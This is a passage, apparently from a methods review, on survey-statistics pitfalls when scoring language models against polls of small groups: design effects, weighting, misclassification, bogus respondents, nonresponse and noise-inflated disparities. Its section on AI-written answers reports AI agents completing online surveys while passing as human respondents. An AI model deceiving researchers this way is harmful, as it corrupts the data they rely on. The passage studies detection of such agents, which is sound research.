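Pew doesn't list design effects for its subgroups, but its margins of error imply them. For an evenly split question, the margin in percentage points is 98 divided by the square root of the effective sample size. The table applies this to the August survey and two others from 2026, using Pew Research Center's methodologies for April and May. The last two rows come from *GSS 2024 AmeriSpeak Oversample*, in which Wells, Sparkman and Bautista (2026) took the median effective sample size across answers to 144 questions.

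| Survey | Group | Respondents | Effective sample size | Design effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, August | All adults | 5,166 | 3,750 | 1.4 |
| Pew, August | Born in 2001 or later | 252 | 171 | 1.5 |
| Pew, April | White Catholics | 376 | 276 | 1.4 |
| Pew, April | Black Protestants | 377 | 208 | 1.8 |
| Pew, May | Republicans aged 18–29 | 344 | 191 | 1.8 |
| Pew, May | Jews | 1,545 | 600 | 2.6 |
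| Pew, May | Muslims | 525 | 185 | 2.8 |
| General Social Survey | Black adults | 592 | 179 | 3.3 |
| General Social Survey | Asian Americans, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders | 185 | 69 | 2.7 |

(The Pew figures are approximate because Pew rounds its margins.)

In the May survey, 344 young Republicans give a slightly more precise result than 525 Muslims. Some evaluations exclude groups with fewer than 100 respondents, but at the Muslims' design effect, 100 respondents have an effective sample size of only 36. No single multiplier would fix this, since the design effects in the table range from 1.4 to 3.3. Kalton, Brick and Lê warn survey planners against simply adopting a design effect from another survey in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*.

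Even the effective sizes in the last two rows are too high for many questions. The General Social Survey's *Quick Guide to Variables in the 2024 GSS Cross-section* shows that the questions on gun laws and abortion appear on only two of the questionnaire's three versions. If the versions are equally common, about 123 of the 185 people in the last row answered them, with an effective size of roughly 46.

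The 2024 General Social Survey has 677 extra Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander respondents. According to the survey's *What's New in 2024*, they are only in the single-year file, not the cumulative file for 1972–2024, and they need their own weight variable.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) asks pollsters to say whether their reported sampling error accounts for weighting and clustering. A fidelity study could report this too, since the weights usually come with the survey data.

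### Where Kish's formula goes wrong

Kish's formula uses only the weights, so it gives the same design effect for every question. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* warns that the result is informative only in special circumstances, as Kish noted in 1992. One problem is that the formula misses the precision a survey gains from calibration. Pew, for example, calibrates its sample to the official 2024 election result. The weighted national share of Trump voters therefore has almost no sampling error, yet the formula would show it as less precise than the share in a simple random sample.

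A small group usually has no such target of its own, so it gains much less from calibration, and Kish's approximation is probably more accurate there than for the whole country. But it can still understate the standard error if the group's heavily weighted members disagree among themselves more than the others do.

Missing weights can also make the design effect misleading. In the European Values Study, some countries supplied no weights in some years (Sweden in 1990, for example), and EVS (2022) gives every respondent in those surveys a weight of 1. Kish's formula then gives a design effect of exactly 1, however unbalanced the sample was.

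### National targets and small groups

Calibration makes the whole sample resemble the country, but it doesn't necessarily make the Muslims in the sample resemble the country's Muslims. Suppose 40% of all adults are under 40, but only a third of respondents are. Calibration to the national age figures multiplies the weights of respondents under 40 by 1.2 and the weights of older respondents by 0.9.

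Suppose half the members of a religious minority are under 40, but only 30% of those in the sample are. The same two factors raise the younger members' share only to 36%. Adding a target for the size of the religious group multiplies all its members' weights by the same number, so the share stays at 36%. If younger and older members differ by 30 points on some question, the group's weighted result is about four points off, and recruiting more people in the same way would not reduce that error.

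Pew Research Center's August survey had a weighting target for religious affiliation but none for age within a religion. For the May survey, which oversampled Jews, Muslims and Latter-day Saints, Pew added targets for gender, age, race and education within each of these groups and trimmed each group's weights separately. The added targets probably explain part of the large design effects for Jews and Muslims, because matching more characteristics tends to make weights less even.

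Weighting covers race better than religion. Pew's regular targets cross race with age, gender and education separately. The weighted sample should therefore have about the right number of Black women and of Black people over 65, but there is no target for Black women over 65.

Without targets, a group's make-up can vary a lot between samples. Wells and colleagues compared Black respondents in the main 2024 General Social Survey with additional Black respondents from a standing panel. Before weighting, 16.8% of the main-survey respondents and 10.1% of the panel respondents were 65 or older. The shares without a high school education were 13.9% and 6.7%.

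### Using, trimming or dropping the weights

Since large weights add so much noise, a researcher might cap them or ignore them altogether. Here is what happens in the cell of 120:

| | Full weights | Weights capped at 6 | No weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heaviest respondent's share of the total | 10% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Result if that person agrees | 57% | 54% | 51% |
| Result if that person disagrees | 47% | 50% | 50% |
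| Effective sample size | 47 | 68 | 120 |
| Standard error at 50% | 7.3 points | 6.1 points | 4.6 points |

The unweighted result is the most precise, but it may describe the wrong population. The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. If the full weights remove all the bias, dropping them lowers the expected error only when the resulting bias is below √(7.3² − 4.6²), or about 5.7 points. For capping them, the limit is about 4.1 points. In a cell of 1,200 people with the same pattern of weights, the limit for dropping them falls to 1.8 points, because a larger sample reduces the variance but not the bias.

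Dropping weights is therefore easiest to justify in small cells, especially if the characteristics used to set the weights have little to do with the question. But nobody knows how much bias this introduces. The gap between the weighted and unweighted results is a poor guide in a cell this small, because here it is +6 points if the respondent with the largest weight agrees and −3 if not.

The direction of the bias in unweighted results is sometimes clear in advance. In April, Pew Research Center oversampled Black Protestants who attend church monthly. Without weights, the 377 Black Protestants in that survey would look more devout than Black Protestants as a whole, and a model that described the group correctly would seem to underestimate their faith. The European Social Survey tells its users to apply weights in every analysis.

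Trimming weights is a compromise that Pew already uses to limit the loss of precision. But Pew sets the cutoffs for the whole sample, or for a whole religious group, so a few large weights can still dominate a small cell. For most evaluations, the best default is to use the published weights, then repeat the calculation with the weights capped within each cell. If a finding about a small group disappears under the cap, it probably depends on a handful of people.

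### Clusters and repeat respondents

The formulas so far also assume that the survey selects each person independently. Face-to-face surveys save travel by interviewing several people in the same area, and neighbours tend to have similar opinions. If each area has b respondents and their answers have an average correlation of ρ, clustering multiplies the variance by

1 + (b − 1)ρ

The General Social Survey's samples in the early 1970s had about five respondents per cluster, and its staff judged 1,500 respondents to be about as informative as a simple random sample of 1,000. An intracluster correlation (ρ) of 0.125 would produce that loss. Older World Values Survey rules required at least 1,000 interviews in at least 30 areas. At those minimums, each area would have about 33 respondents, and even a ρ of 0.05 would reduce the effective sample size to about 380. For its 2017–2020 wave, the World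 Values Survey instead set targets for effective sample size of 1,000 for small countries, 1,200 for most others and at least 1,500 for large and diverse ones.

Clustering affects results less for a small group whose members are spread thinly over many areas, because b for that group is then close to 1. Mormons are an exception. The General Social Survey's coverage of them rose significantly in the 1980s because a new set of sampling areas included one in Utah. When many of a group's respondents come from one place, the group's result partly reflects that place.

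Pew draws households from a national list of addresses, so geographic clustering is a minor problem for its panel. But the same people answer one survey after another. In May 2026, Pew invited all 11,190 active panel members and 10,091 responded. Unless many new members joined over the summer, roughly nine in ten August respondents had probably also answered in May. OpinionQA's 15 polls all come from this panel, so the same members of a small group are likely to appear repeatedly.

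When the same people answer two questions, the sampling errors correlate as strongly as the answers do. The previous section's example had a perfect model, 500 questions and a group of 50 people evenly split on each question. A correlation of 0.1 between the answers to any two questions widens the 95% interval for the model's average gap from 5.3–6.0 points to about 4.8–6.5, as if there were only 93 independent questions.

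The loss is far greater for a score that keeps the direction of each error, such as how far left of the group a model is. For such a score, the 500 questions give about as much information as 10 independent ones. Resampling whole people, as SubPOP's bootstrap does, accounts for these correlations. In a clustered survey, the researcher should resample whole areas, which the General Social Survey includes variables to identify.

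### Weighting cells in an average

Respondent weights determine what counts as a cell's human answer. A study that combines the scores of several cells needs a second set of weights, which determine how much each cell's mismatch counts. Suppose a group consists of a large cell with 90% of its members and a small cell with 10%, and two models have these scores:

| | Large cell | Small cell | Average, cells equal | Average, by population |
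| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.825 | 0.925 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Model A is better at matching the cell of a randomly chosen member, and Model B is better on the average cell. Both averages are valid, but a paper that reports only one should say which of these it measures. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* averages over 22 groups, so Hindus count as much as far larger groups.

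The same choice comes up when averaging across countries. The World Values Survey (2023) has a population weight that makes each of its 3,036 Chinese respondents represent 458,827 people. With that weight, a global average mostly describes a few very large countries. The World Values Survey (2024) also has an "equilibration weight", which is meant to make countries count equally.

Weighting cells equally gives the noisiest ones more influence than weighting them by population. If the large cell above has 450 respondents, the small one has 50 and both are evenly split, a perfect model's average gap is 3.8 points with equal weights and 2.3 with population weights. Weighting cells by their number of respondents also reduces noise, but the average then depends on whom the pollster oversampled. In Pew's May survey, for example, Jews were 12% of respondents, several times their share of US adults.

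Pooling the respondents first and scoring the group as a whole gives yet another result. If a model's figure is ten points too high for Black women and ten points too low for Black men, the errors nearly cancel, and its score for Black adults is almost perfect.

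## Survey errors that larger samples do not remove

A larger sample reduces sampling error, but it does not remove the error that arises when people are wrongly recorded as members of a group, or when members who refuse to answer hold different opinions than those who respond. These errors are often worst in small groups.

### Wrong boxes in a rare group

Suppose 100 of 10,000 survey respondents belong to a minority and all tick its box, but 0.5% of the other 9,900 also tick it by mistake. About 50 of the 150 people recorded as members, or a third, would then not belong to the group.

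Let g be the group's share of the sample and f the share of outsiders who tick its box. If every real member ticks it too, outsiders make up this share of the cell:

c = f(1 − g) / (f(1 − g) + g)

The number of respondents does not appear in the formula. Now take an answer that a share p of the real members choose and a share r of the outsiders in the cell. The measured share is

m = (1 − c)p + cr

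so the survey misses the true figure by c(r − p). In the table, 30% of the members agree with a statement, compared with 60% of everyone else, and people who tick the box by mistake answer like everyone else.

| Group's share of the sample | Outsiders in the cell | Measured share | Apparent error of a model that answers 30% | Apparent error of a model that answers 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
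| 10% | 4% | 31% | 1 point | 29 points |
| 1% | 33% | 40% | 10 points | 20 points |
| 0.4% | 55% | 47% | 17 points | 13 points |

For the 1% group, the faithful model looks ten points wrong, and a model that answers 40% looks perfect. When a group is rarer than the mistakes that place outsiders in it, the recorded group contains more outsiders than members, and a model that gives the majority's answer scores better than the faithful one. With a hundred times as many respondents, the standard error for the 1% group would fall from 4.0 points to 0.4, but the ten-point error would remain. A bootstrap floor also omits this error, because it resamples the outsiders along with the members.

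A dispute over non-citizen voters shows how a few wrong answers can distort results for a small group. Richman and two colleagues had used the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large US survey, to estimate how many non-citizens vote. Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner (2015), in *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, checked a panel that had answered the citizenship question in both 2010 and 2012. In 2012, 105 people said they were non-citizens, but 20 of them had said they were citizens two years earlier. Those 20 were 0.1% of the people who had said they were citizens, but 19% of the 2012 non-citizen group. Official records showed that three of the 20 had voted in 2010, and that none of the 85 who said they were non-citizens both times had done so. Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that the three were almost certainly citizens who had ticked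 the wrong box.

Richman, Earnest and Chattha (2016), in *Learning from small subsamples without cherry picking*, reply that other checks for response error still show some non-citizens voting. About 70% of citizens in the panel voted. If the 20 respondents were typical citizens, about 14 of them should have voted, but only three did. Perhaps careless respondents vote less, or some of the 20 were non-citizens whose 2010 answer was wrong. Either way, a researcher can't assume that people misclassified into a cell answer like the majority.

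Richman and colleagues suggest asking about group membership twice in the same survey. At an error rate of 0.1%, about 19 of 19,000 citizens would choose the wrong group once, but almost none would do so twice if their mistakes were independent. Repeating the question does not catch people who lie consistently.

### Correcting for uncertain membership

If a researcher knows c and r, the mixture formula gives the true share:

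p = (m − cr) / (1 − c)

For the 1% group, this correction raises the standard error from 4 points to 6. The corrected share also depends heavily on c, the fraction of the cell made up of outsiders. With r at 60%, the corrected share is 35% if c is a fifth and 27% if c is two fifths.

Health researchers have studied a similar problem, since medical records often lack a patient's race. They estimate the probability that a patient belongs to each group from surname and neighbourhood, then weight the patient by that probability. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, derive the bias this causes when they compare a medical algorithm's performance across groups. For a simple share, such as the share who agree with a statement, their result becomes

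bias = [ (1 − m) · a · e₁ − m · (1 − a) · e₀ ] / g

Here a is the share of the whole sample that agrees, e₁ is the average error in the membership probability among people who agree, and e₀ is the same average among people who disagree. The formula also works for a survey, where a ticked box counts as a probability of 1. For the 1% group, e₁ and e₀ are both only about half a percentage point, but dividing by g multiplies errors by 100, and the bias is again ten points.

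Nobody can calculate e₁ and e₀ without knowing who really belongs to the group, so Wastvedt and colleagues try a range of plausible values, correct the estimate for each combination, and report the full span of results with bootstrap intervals. The same approach would suit model evaluations. If the corrected share could be from 27% to 35%, the survey is no reason to fault a model that answers 30%, but a model that answers 60% is clearly wrong.

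### Bogus respondents

Few people misreport by mistake, but some do it for money. Online opt-in polls recruit through advertisements, email lists and self-enrolment, and pay a small reward for each completed survey. Pew uses the term "bogus respondents" for people who want only the reward and make no effort to answer truthfully. Some aren't in the country being surveyed. A researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* found that apparent bots were often people abroad with little or no English.

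Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) compares three opt-in samples with three panels recruited by random sampling, each with about 5,000 people. Pew checked 25 characteristics against high-quality government data. The table lists average errors in percentage points.

| Group | Opt-in samples | Randomly recruited panels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 65 and over | 2.6 | 1.7 to 2.6 |
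| Aged 30–64 | 7.5 | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| Aged 18–29 | 11.2 | 3.6 to 3.8 |
| White | 5.8 | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| Black | 7.2 | 3.6 to 3.8 |
| Hispanic | 10.8 | 3.6 to 3.8 |

(For the panels, Pew gives a range that covers several groups.)

Sampling error can't explain an average error of 11 points, because it would average less than 2 points even with only 500 people in a group. False answers are a better explanation. Official data show that about 0.1% of adults received three or four of the government benefits on Pew's list in a year, but 15% to 18% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they had.

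Bogus respondents may claim to be young or Hispanic because researchers often look for people in these groups, or because they answer "yes" to everything, including the question about Hispanic origin. Posing as an older person also took more effort, because respondents chose their year of birth from a menu with recent years at the top. Pew doesn't think that young or Hispanic people are less honest.

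In a December 2023 opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. A month later, 3% agreed when asked the same question in Pew's own panel, according to Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*. If bogus respondents explain the whole difference, the mixture formula implies that they made up at least 17.5% of the recorded under-30s, the minimum that applies if all of them agreed with the statement. A model that estimated the share at 3% would have appeared to be off by 17 points when judged against the opt-in poll.

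Screening respondents helps only partly. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three screening methods on 11,114 opt-in respondents. One used trap questions, such as whether the respondent had ever visited the International Space Station, and 18% of the sample failed at least one. Removing those who failed cut the share of Hispanic respondents who answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions from 13% to no more than 2%. But moving an answer to the top of the list, which would have almost no effect on careful respondents, still raised its share among Hispanic respondents by an average of 5 points, down from 12 before screening.

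Keeping only respondents whose details matched a voter register made the data worse, mainly because many genuine respondents had declined to give their name and address. People can't volunteer for Pew's own panel, so bogus respondents are a minor problem for OpinionQA and SubPOP, but they are a much bigger problem for any evaluation whose reference survey is an opt-in poll.

### AI-written answers

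People can now also have an AI fill in surveys for them. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent whose answers passed for human. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing one survey's checks is much easier than keeping up a credible account on a commercial platform. (One of them works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents, and another used to advise it.)

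Estimates of how often AI agents complete online surveys differ widely. Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk as AI agents, and 1% or fewer on every other platform. The flagged answers looked more like those of older scripted bots than of language models. In a pilot test, their detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Prolific funded the study, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't examine the detector.

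*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6% to 41% of respondents on seven online platforms failed its tests for AI agents, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those failures may come from inattentive humans, who are probably more common online than in a supervised room. In *The Bots Have Arrived*, Robinson of the survey company CloudResearch reports finding autonomous agents on the company's platforms, a few months after writing that the company had found none.

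Partial use of AI is probably more common. In one pilot described in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. This doesn't prove they used AI, and people have less reason to use it on multiple-choice questions, which most fidelity scores rely on.

AI-written answers are a particular problem for fidelity scores because they make the survey resemble the models. If 16% of a cell's answers are AI-written and the tested model answers the same way, its true error of 20 points would appear as about 17. OpinionQA's polls predate ChatGPT, so they should be nearly free of this problem, but newer online surveys may not be.

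### Members who never answer

Random recruitment keeps out most bogus respondents, but it doesn't prevent nonresponse. In a Pew survey from autumn 2023, 92% of invited panel members responded, but the response rate was 3% after including everyone who had declined to join the panel or had left it (Pew Research Center, 2023).

A low response rate biases a survey only if people who refuse have different opinions from people who answer. Suppose half of a group trusts public institutions, and 4% of that half take part compared with 2% of the rest. Then 67% of respondents trust institutions, and a model that correctly put the figure at 50% would seem to underestimate trust by 17 points. Weighting by age, sex and education would not help if trusting and distrustful members are alike in those respects. Pew says its kind of panel still has too many people who are active in politics and civic life.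 Weighting to national targets for party and past vote corrects some of this for the country as a whole, but less reliably within a small group.

Pew interviews its panel in English and Spanish, which excludes Asian Americans who speak neither well. If they were a fifth of all Asian adults and differed from other Asian adults by 25 points on some question, the survey result would be 5 points off. Pew oversampled Asian adults in the 2023 survey, which makes the result more precise for those who could answer but still leaves out those who couldn't.

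### Categories that are too broad

Some survey results can be accurate for a category as a whole but not for the communities within it. Pew Research Center counts 23 million Asian Americans, with roots in more than 20 countries. Suppose a category consists of two equally large communities, and 80% of one agree with a statement but only 20% of the other. The average for the category is 50%, so a model that answers 50% would get a perfect score even though it is off by 30 points for each community. The two errors cancel because they are in opposite directions, as in the pooled score for Black adults.

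The result also depends on the mix of people in the sample. If 70% of the respondents came from the first community, the survey would give 62%, and the same model would appear to be off by 12 points. "Other race" and "other religion" are the hardest cases because their membership depends on which answer options the survey offers, so two polls can use the same label for different sets of people.

### How large the total error is

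Elections let researchers compare polls with the actual results. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr et al., 2018) analysed 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level US races. The typical error was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what the usual margins of error imply. The polls' 95% confidence intervals contained the result for only 73% of Senate polls, 74% of polls for governor and 88% of presidential polls. Polls of the same race also tended to miss in the same direction, by about 2 points on average, so averaging them did not remove this shared error.

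It is tempting to double every margin of error, but that would be a poor rule for small groups. In the comments on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post about these results, Andrew Gelman, one of the study's authors, agreed that the factor of two is not a general principle, since bias doesn't shrink with sample size as the margin does. Since bias and standard error add up in squares, a bias of 3 points on an evenly split question gives these totals:

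| Respondents | Standard error | Typical total error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 7.1 points | 7.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 3.4 points |
| 100,000 | 0.2 points | 3.0 points |

With 50 respondents, a 3-point bias hardly matters on a single question. It matters more when a researcher averages over hundreds of questions where the group's bias is in the same direction, because averaging removes much of the sampling error but none of the bias. Small groups often have a bias well above 3 points, for the reasons already described.

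A very large survey can have a tiny margin of error and still be badly wrong. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) examines a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021, the survey's estimate of the share of adults with a first COVID-19 vaccination was 17 percentage points too high. A simple random sample of nine people would typically have been at least as accurate. The estimate from the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, which had about 75,000 responses, was 14 points too high.

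A reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), points out that the Facebook survey was meant to detect trends, which it can do even with a large bias if the bias stays about the same over time. A survey can also measure the gap between two groups correctly if its bias is the same for both, but Pew's results for young and older adults show that the bias can differ greatly between groups.

### Comparing two surveys

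A 95% confidence interval reflects how much an estimate would vary across random samples drawn in the same way. It does not account for errors from misclassified group members, false answers or people the survey never reached. A second survey that asks the same questions but recruits respondents independently can reveal some of these errors.

Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard errors of a group's result in the two surveys. If sampling error were the only problem, the squared difference between the results would average s₁² + s₂². Suppose each survey has 200 members of an evenly split group, so that both standard errors are 3.5 points and s₁² + s₂² is 25. If the squared differences actually average 64 over many questions, the remaining 39 comes from sources other than sampling, which typically make the surveys differ by √39, or about 6 points. With 50 members in each survey, sampling error alone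 would contribute 100, and detecting the same non-sampling difference would take far more questions.

Comparing two surveys doesn't show which one is wrong, and it misses errors that both share. The Facebook and Census estimates of vaccination were only 3 points apart, but both were at least 14 points too high. The second survey should therefore differ from the first in how it finds people and which languages it interviews them in. Two English-only polls could agree closely about Asian Americans because both left out those who can't be interviewed in English.

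## Why noise exaggerates gaps between groups

Researchers commonly measure how unequally a model represents different groups by the gap between the best and worst group scores, or by the typical deviation from the average score. Noise in the group scores makes both measures too large, even if each score is right on average.

### How noise widens the spread

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show the problem for classifiers, such as spam filters, whose accuracy can differ between groups of users. They examine six ways to summarize the disparity between groups, five of which they found in research papers or fairness software. In their simulations, all six overestimate the true disparity.

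Noise tends to inflate the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between a group's score and the mean of all the groups. Suppose noise raises or lowers a group's score by 5 points with equal probability. A group whose true score equals the mean should contribute 0, but it contributes 5 either way. A group whose true score is 10 points above the mean contributes 15 or 5, which still averages 10. Noise therefore increases the average contribution of groups near the mean without reducing that of the others. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function, such as the absolute value, is never smaller than the function of the average.

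For the variance, the size of the bias is known exactly:

average observed variance = true variance + (1/K) Σ σₖ²

Here K is the number of groups and σₖ is the standard error of group k's score. The formula follows from writing each score as the true value plus an error. The squared deviation from the mean then has a true part, an error part and a product of the two that averages to zero. The squared error parts add up, on average, to (K − 1)/K times the sum of the sampling variances, because the mean of the scores is itself shifted by the errors. Dividing by K − 1, as the usual variance formula does, leaves the average sampling variance.

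In one of their simulations, Lum and colleagues give a model the same true accuracy, 80%, in 100 groups of 50 people. Sampling error alone gives the measured scores a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 points. The best group would typically score about 93% and the worst about 65%, a gap of 28 points.

The gap depends heavily on how many groups a researcher divides the sample into. The table shows results for 5,000 people divided into equal groups, again with a true accuracy of 80% in each.

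| Groups | People per group | Standard deviation of scores | Typical gap between best and worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.3 points | 3 points |
| 15 | 333 | 2.2 points | 8 points |
| 40 | 125 | 3.6 points | 15 points |
| 100 | 50 | 5.7 points | 28 points |

If the data had 15 age groups and 40 languages, a model that performed equally well for every group would seem to have larger gaps between languages than between age groups. Lum and colleagues warn that developers might then give up accuracy for everyone to fix a disparity that doesn't exist.

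### Correcting the spread

Since the bias in the variance is known, a researcher can subtract an estimate of it:

corrected variance = observed variance − (1/K) Σ σ̂ₖ²

The statistician William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954, and researchers have long used it when combining the results of many studies. When the score is accuracy, σ̂ₖ² is Yₖ(1 − Yₖ)/nₖ, where Yₖ is the group's observed score and nₖ its size. If the estimator gives a negative value, Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

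The corrected variance is still an estimate. With 100 groups of 50 respondents and no true differences between groups, it would be zero in about half of all datasets and positive in the rest. The positive estimates would typically correspond to a standard deviation of about 2 points. A researcher therefore also needs an interval, and the obvious way to get one is to bootstrap the corrected variance.

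That fails badly because resampling respondents adds a second round of sampling error about as large as the first, as it does with intervals around a distance. In the bootstrap samples, the standard deviation across the 100 equal groups is about 8.0 points. Subtracting the sampling variance once still leaves a standard deviation of about 5.7 points.

The "double-corrected" estimator subtracts both rounds. For a group with score Yₖ* in a bootstrap sample, the amount to subtract is

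2Yₖ*(1 − Yₖ*)/nₖ − Yₖ*(1 − Yₖ*)/nₖ²

Lum and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets in each of four scenarios and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true variance. In scenarios where group sizes differed, the sizes ranged from 10 to 90 people. Where true accuracy differed between groups, it ranged from 10% to 90%.

| Scenario | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
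| Equal sizes, equal accuracy | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal accuracy | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal accuracy | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal accuracy | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The ordinary bootstrap thus performs very poorly even when the true differences between groups are enormous.

The correction also changes conclusions on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult income dataset, 48,842 records from a 1994 census database, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared the share of high earners that the classifier correctly identified in each of five racial groups and eight age groups. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people, and the comparison used only the high earners among them. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both race and age, which suggested a clear disparity,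 but the double-corrected intervals included zero. With so few people, a large disparity could also go unnoticed, so this result doesn't show that the classifier treats the groups equally.

### When the score is a distance from a survey

A small group's accuracy is about as likely to come out too high as too low. But when the score is a distance from a survey, each group has its own noise floor, so small groups' scores are worse on average as well as more variable. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a similar problem with measures of how well predicted risks match actual outcomes, and concludes that fair comparisons between groups of different sizes need measures whose bias doesn't depend on sample size.

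Suppose a perfect model answers 500 yes/no questions for five groups of 1,000, 500, 200, 100 and 50 respondents, each evenly split on every question. Its average gap from the survey ranges from 1.3 points for the largest group to 5.6 for the smallest, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points across the groups. If the questions are independent, Cochran's correction removes less than 1% of the variance between groups, because it subtracts only the random scatter of each group's average, which is tiny over 500 questions. Each group's noise floor, the average gap that sampling noise alone produces, has to be removed first, ideally by scoring in squared distances. Cochran's correction can then account for the remaining scatter.

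The effect of the floors depends on how accurate the model is. In this example, a model has the same true error on every question in two evenly split groups, one with 1,000 respondents and one with 50. All figures are in points.

| True error in both groups | Measured, 1,000 respondents | Measured, 50 respondents | Apparent disparity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.3 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
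| 10 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

If a model is 20 points off everywhere, the noise floors create no disparity between groups on average, though individual questions remain noisy. As models improve, their true errors shrink while the floors stay the same, so noise will account for a growing share of measured disparities.

AI models can also exaggerate gaps between groups, independently of survey noise. *When Synthetic Users Fail* found that the models it tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, exaggerate gaps in their own answers two- to fourfold. In the US data, for example, political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but as much as 67% of the variation in a model's answers. Survey noise can't be the cause, because the human figures come from thousands of respondents. With small human samples, noise would hide some of this stereotyping,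 because it would make the human groups look more different than they are, and the model's exaggerated differences would look more realistic.

### The group at the bottom of the ranking

Many papers name the group that a model represents worst. That group usually ranks last partly because of a real problem and partly because its sampling error happened to be unfavourable. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) describes the same effect at the other end of a ranking, called the winner's curse, in which people are more likely to choose an option when they overestimate its value. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) points out that in league tables of neighbourhoods or firms, estimates near the top are too high on average and estimates near the bottom are too low.

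Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this selection. In the example with 100 equal groups, the lowest-scoring group would score about 65%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 78%. The interval excludes the true value of 80%, and a new sample of 50 people from the same group would score 80% on average.

When groups differ in size, the small ones tend to rank both highest and lowest. Gelman (2016) recalls Howard Wainer's account of how the Gates Foundation spent millions of dollars on small schools. Small schools had the best test results, but also the worst, because averages over few pupils vary more. Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, describe the same pattern in maps of cancer rates by county. If ten groups of 1,000 and ten groups of 50 were all evenly split on a question, the group with the lowest survey result would be one of the small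 ones about 99 times out of 100.

Distance scores make this pattern one-sided. If a model is nearly perfect and the researcher averages over many questions, small groups mostly rank at the bottom and almost never reach the top. Someone who saw only the ranking might conclude that the model neglects minorities.

Selecting questions can have a similar effect. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers. To test how well the models simulate specific groups, they chose the questions on which the groups' answers differed most. The models did worse on specific groups than on the general population, and Hu and colleagues note that this drop is probably an upper bound because of how they chose the questions. Noise is another reason to think so, because some questions will have been chosen because of sampling error, which no model can predict.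 The surveys in this test are large, so the effect is probably small for big groups. The drop was 1.2 points on their 100-point scale for groups defined by gender, 4.8 for religious affiliation and 9.9 for religious practice. Noise may explain a little of that difference too, since gender groups are about half of a sample each and some religions are rare.

Noise also affects a measure of whether a model matches the same groups best on every topic. Santurkar and colleagues identified the group that each model matched best overall, then calculated the share of 23 topics on which that group was also the best match. A perfectly consistent model would score 1. The nine models scored between 0.388 and 0.622, averaged over attributes such as religion and income, and they concluded that the models express "a patchwork of disparate opinions".

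But the group in first place often leads by very little. For text-davinci-002, the score was 0.764 for people earning $100,000 or more and 0.762 for each of the next two income groups. A topic has about 65 questions on average. If each income group had 1,000 respondents, sampling error in the difference between two groups would typically be about 0.002 per topic, as large as the lead. Even if the true lead were 0.002 on every topic, the highest earners would come first on only about three quarters of them, and on fewer if the groups were smaller. Some of the inconsistency is probably real, since models that were liberal on most topics matched conservatives on religion. To separate real inconsistency from noise, a researcher would also have to calculate what a consistent model would score with the same noise.

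One remedy is to choose the worst group using half of the respondents and measure its score with the other half. Selection then no longer biases the score, although each half has a higher noise floor than the full sample. Other corrections use all the data. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) describes one that adjusts more when several groups are close to last place and hardly at all when one group is far behind. The method also extends to inferring which group is truly the most extreme. However, *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that removing the bias from an estimate tends to increase its variance, which makes firm conclusions harder to draw.

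### Ranking by the lower end of an interval

Czolgowski and Iyasele ranked groups by the lower end of a bootstrap interval and targeted each model's five worst groups for extra training. All five were American for Bielik-11B, a Polish model, and Chinese for Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model.

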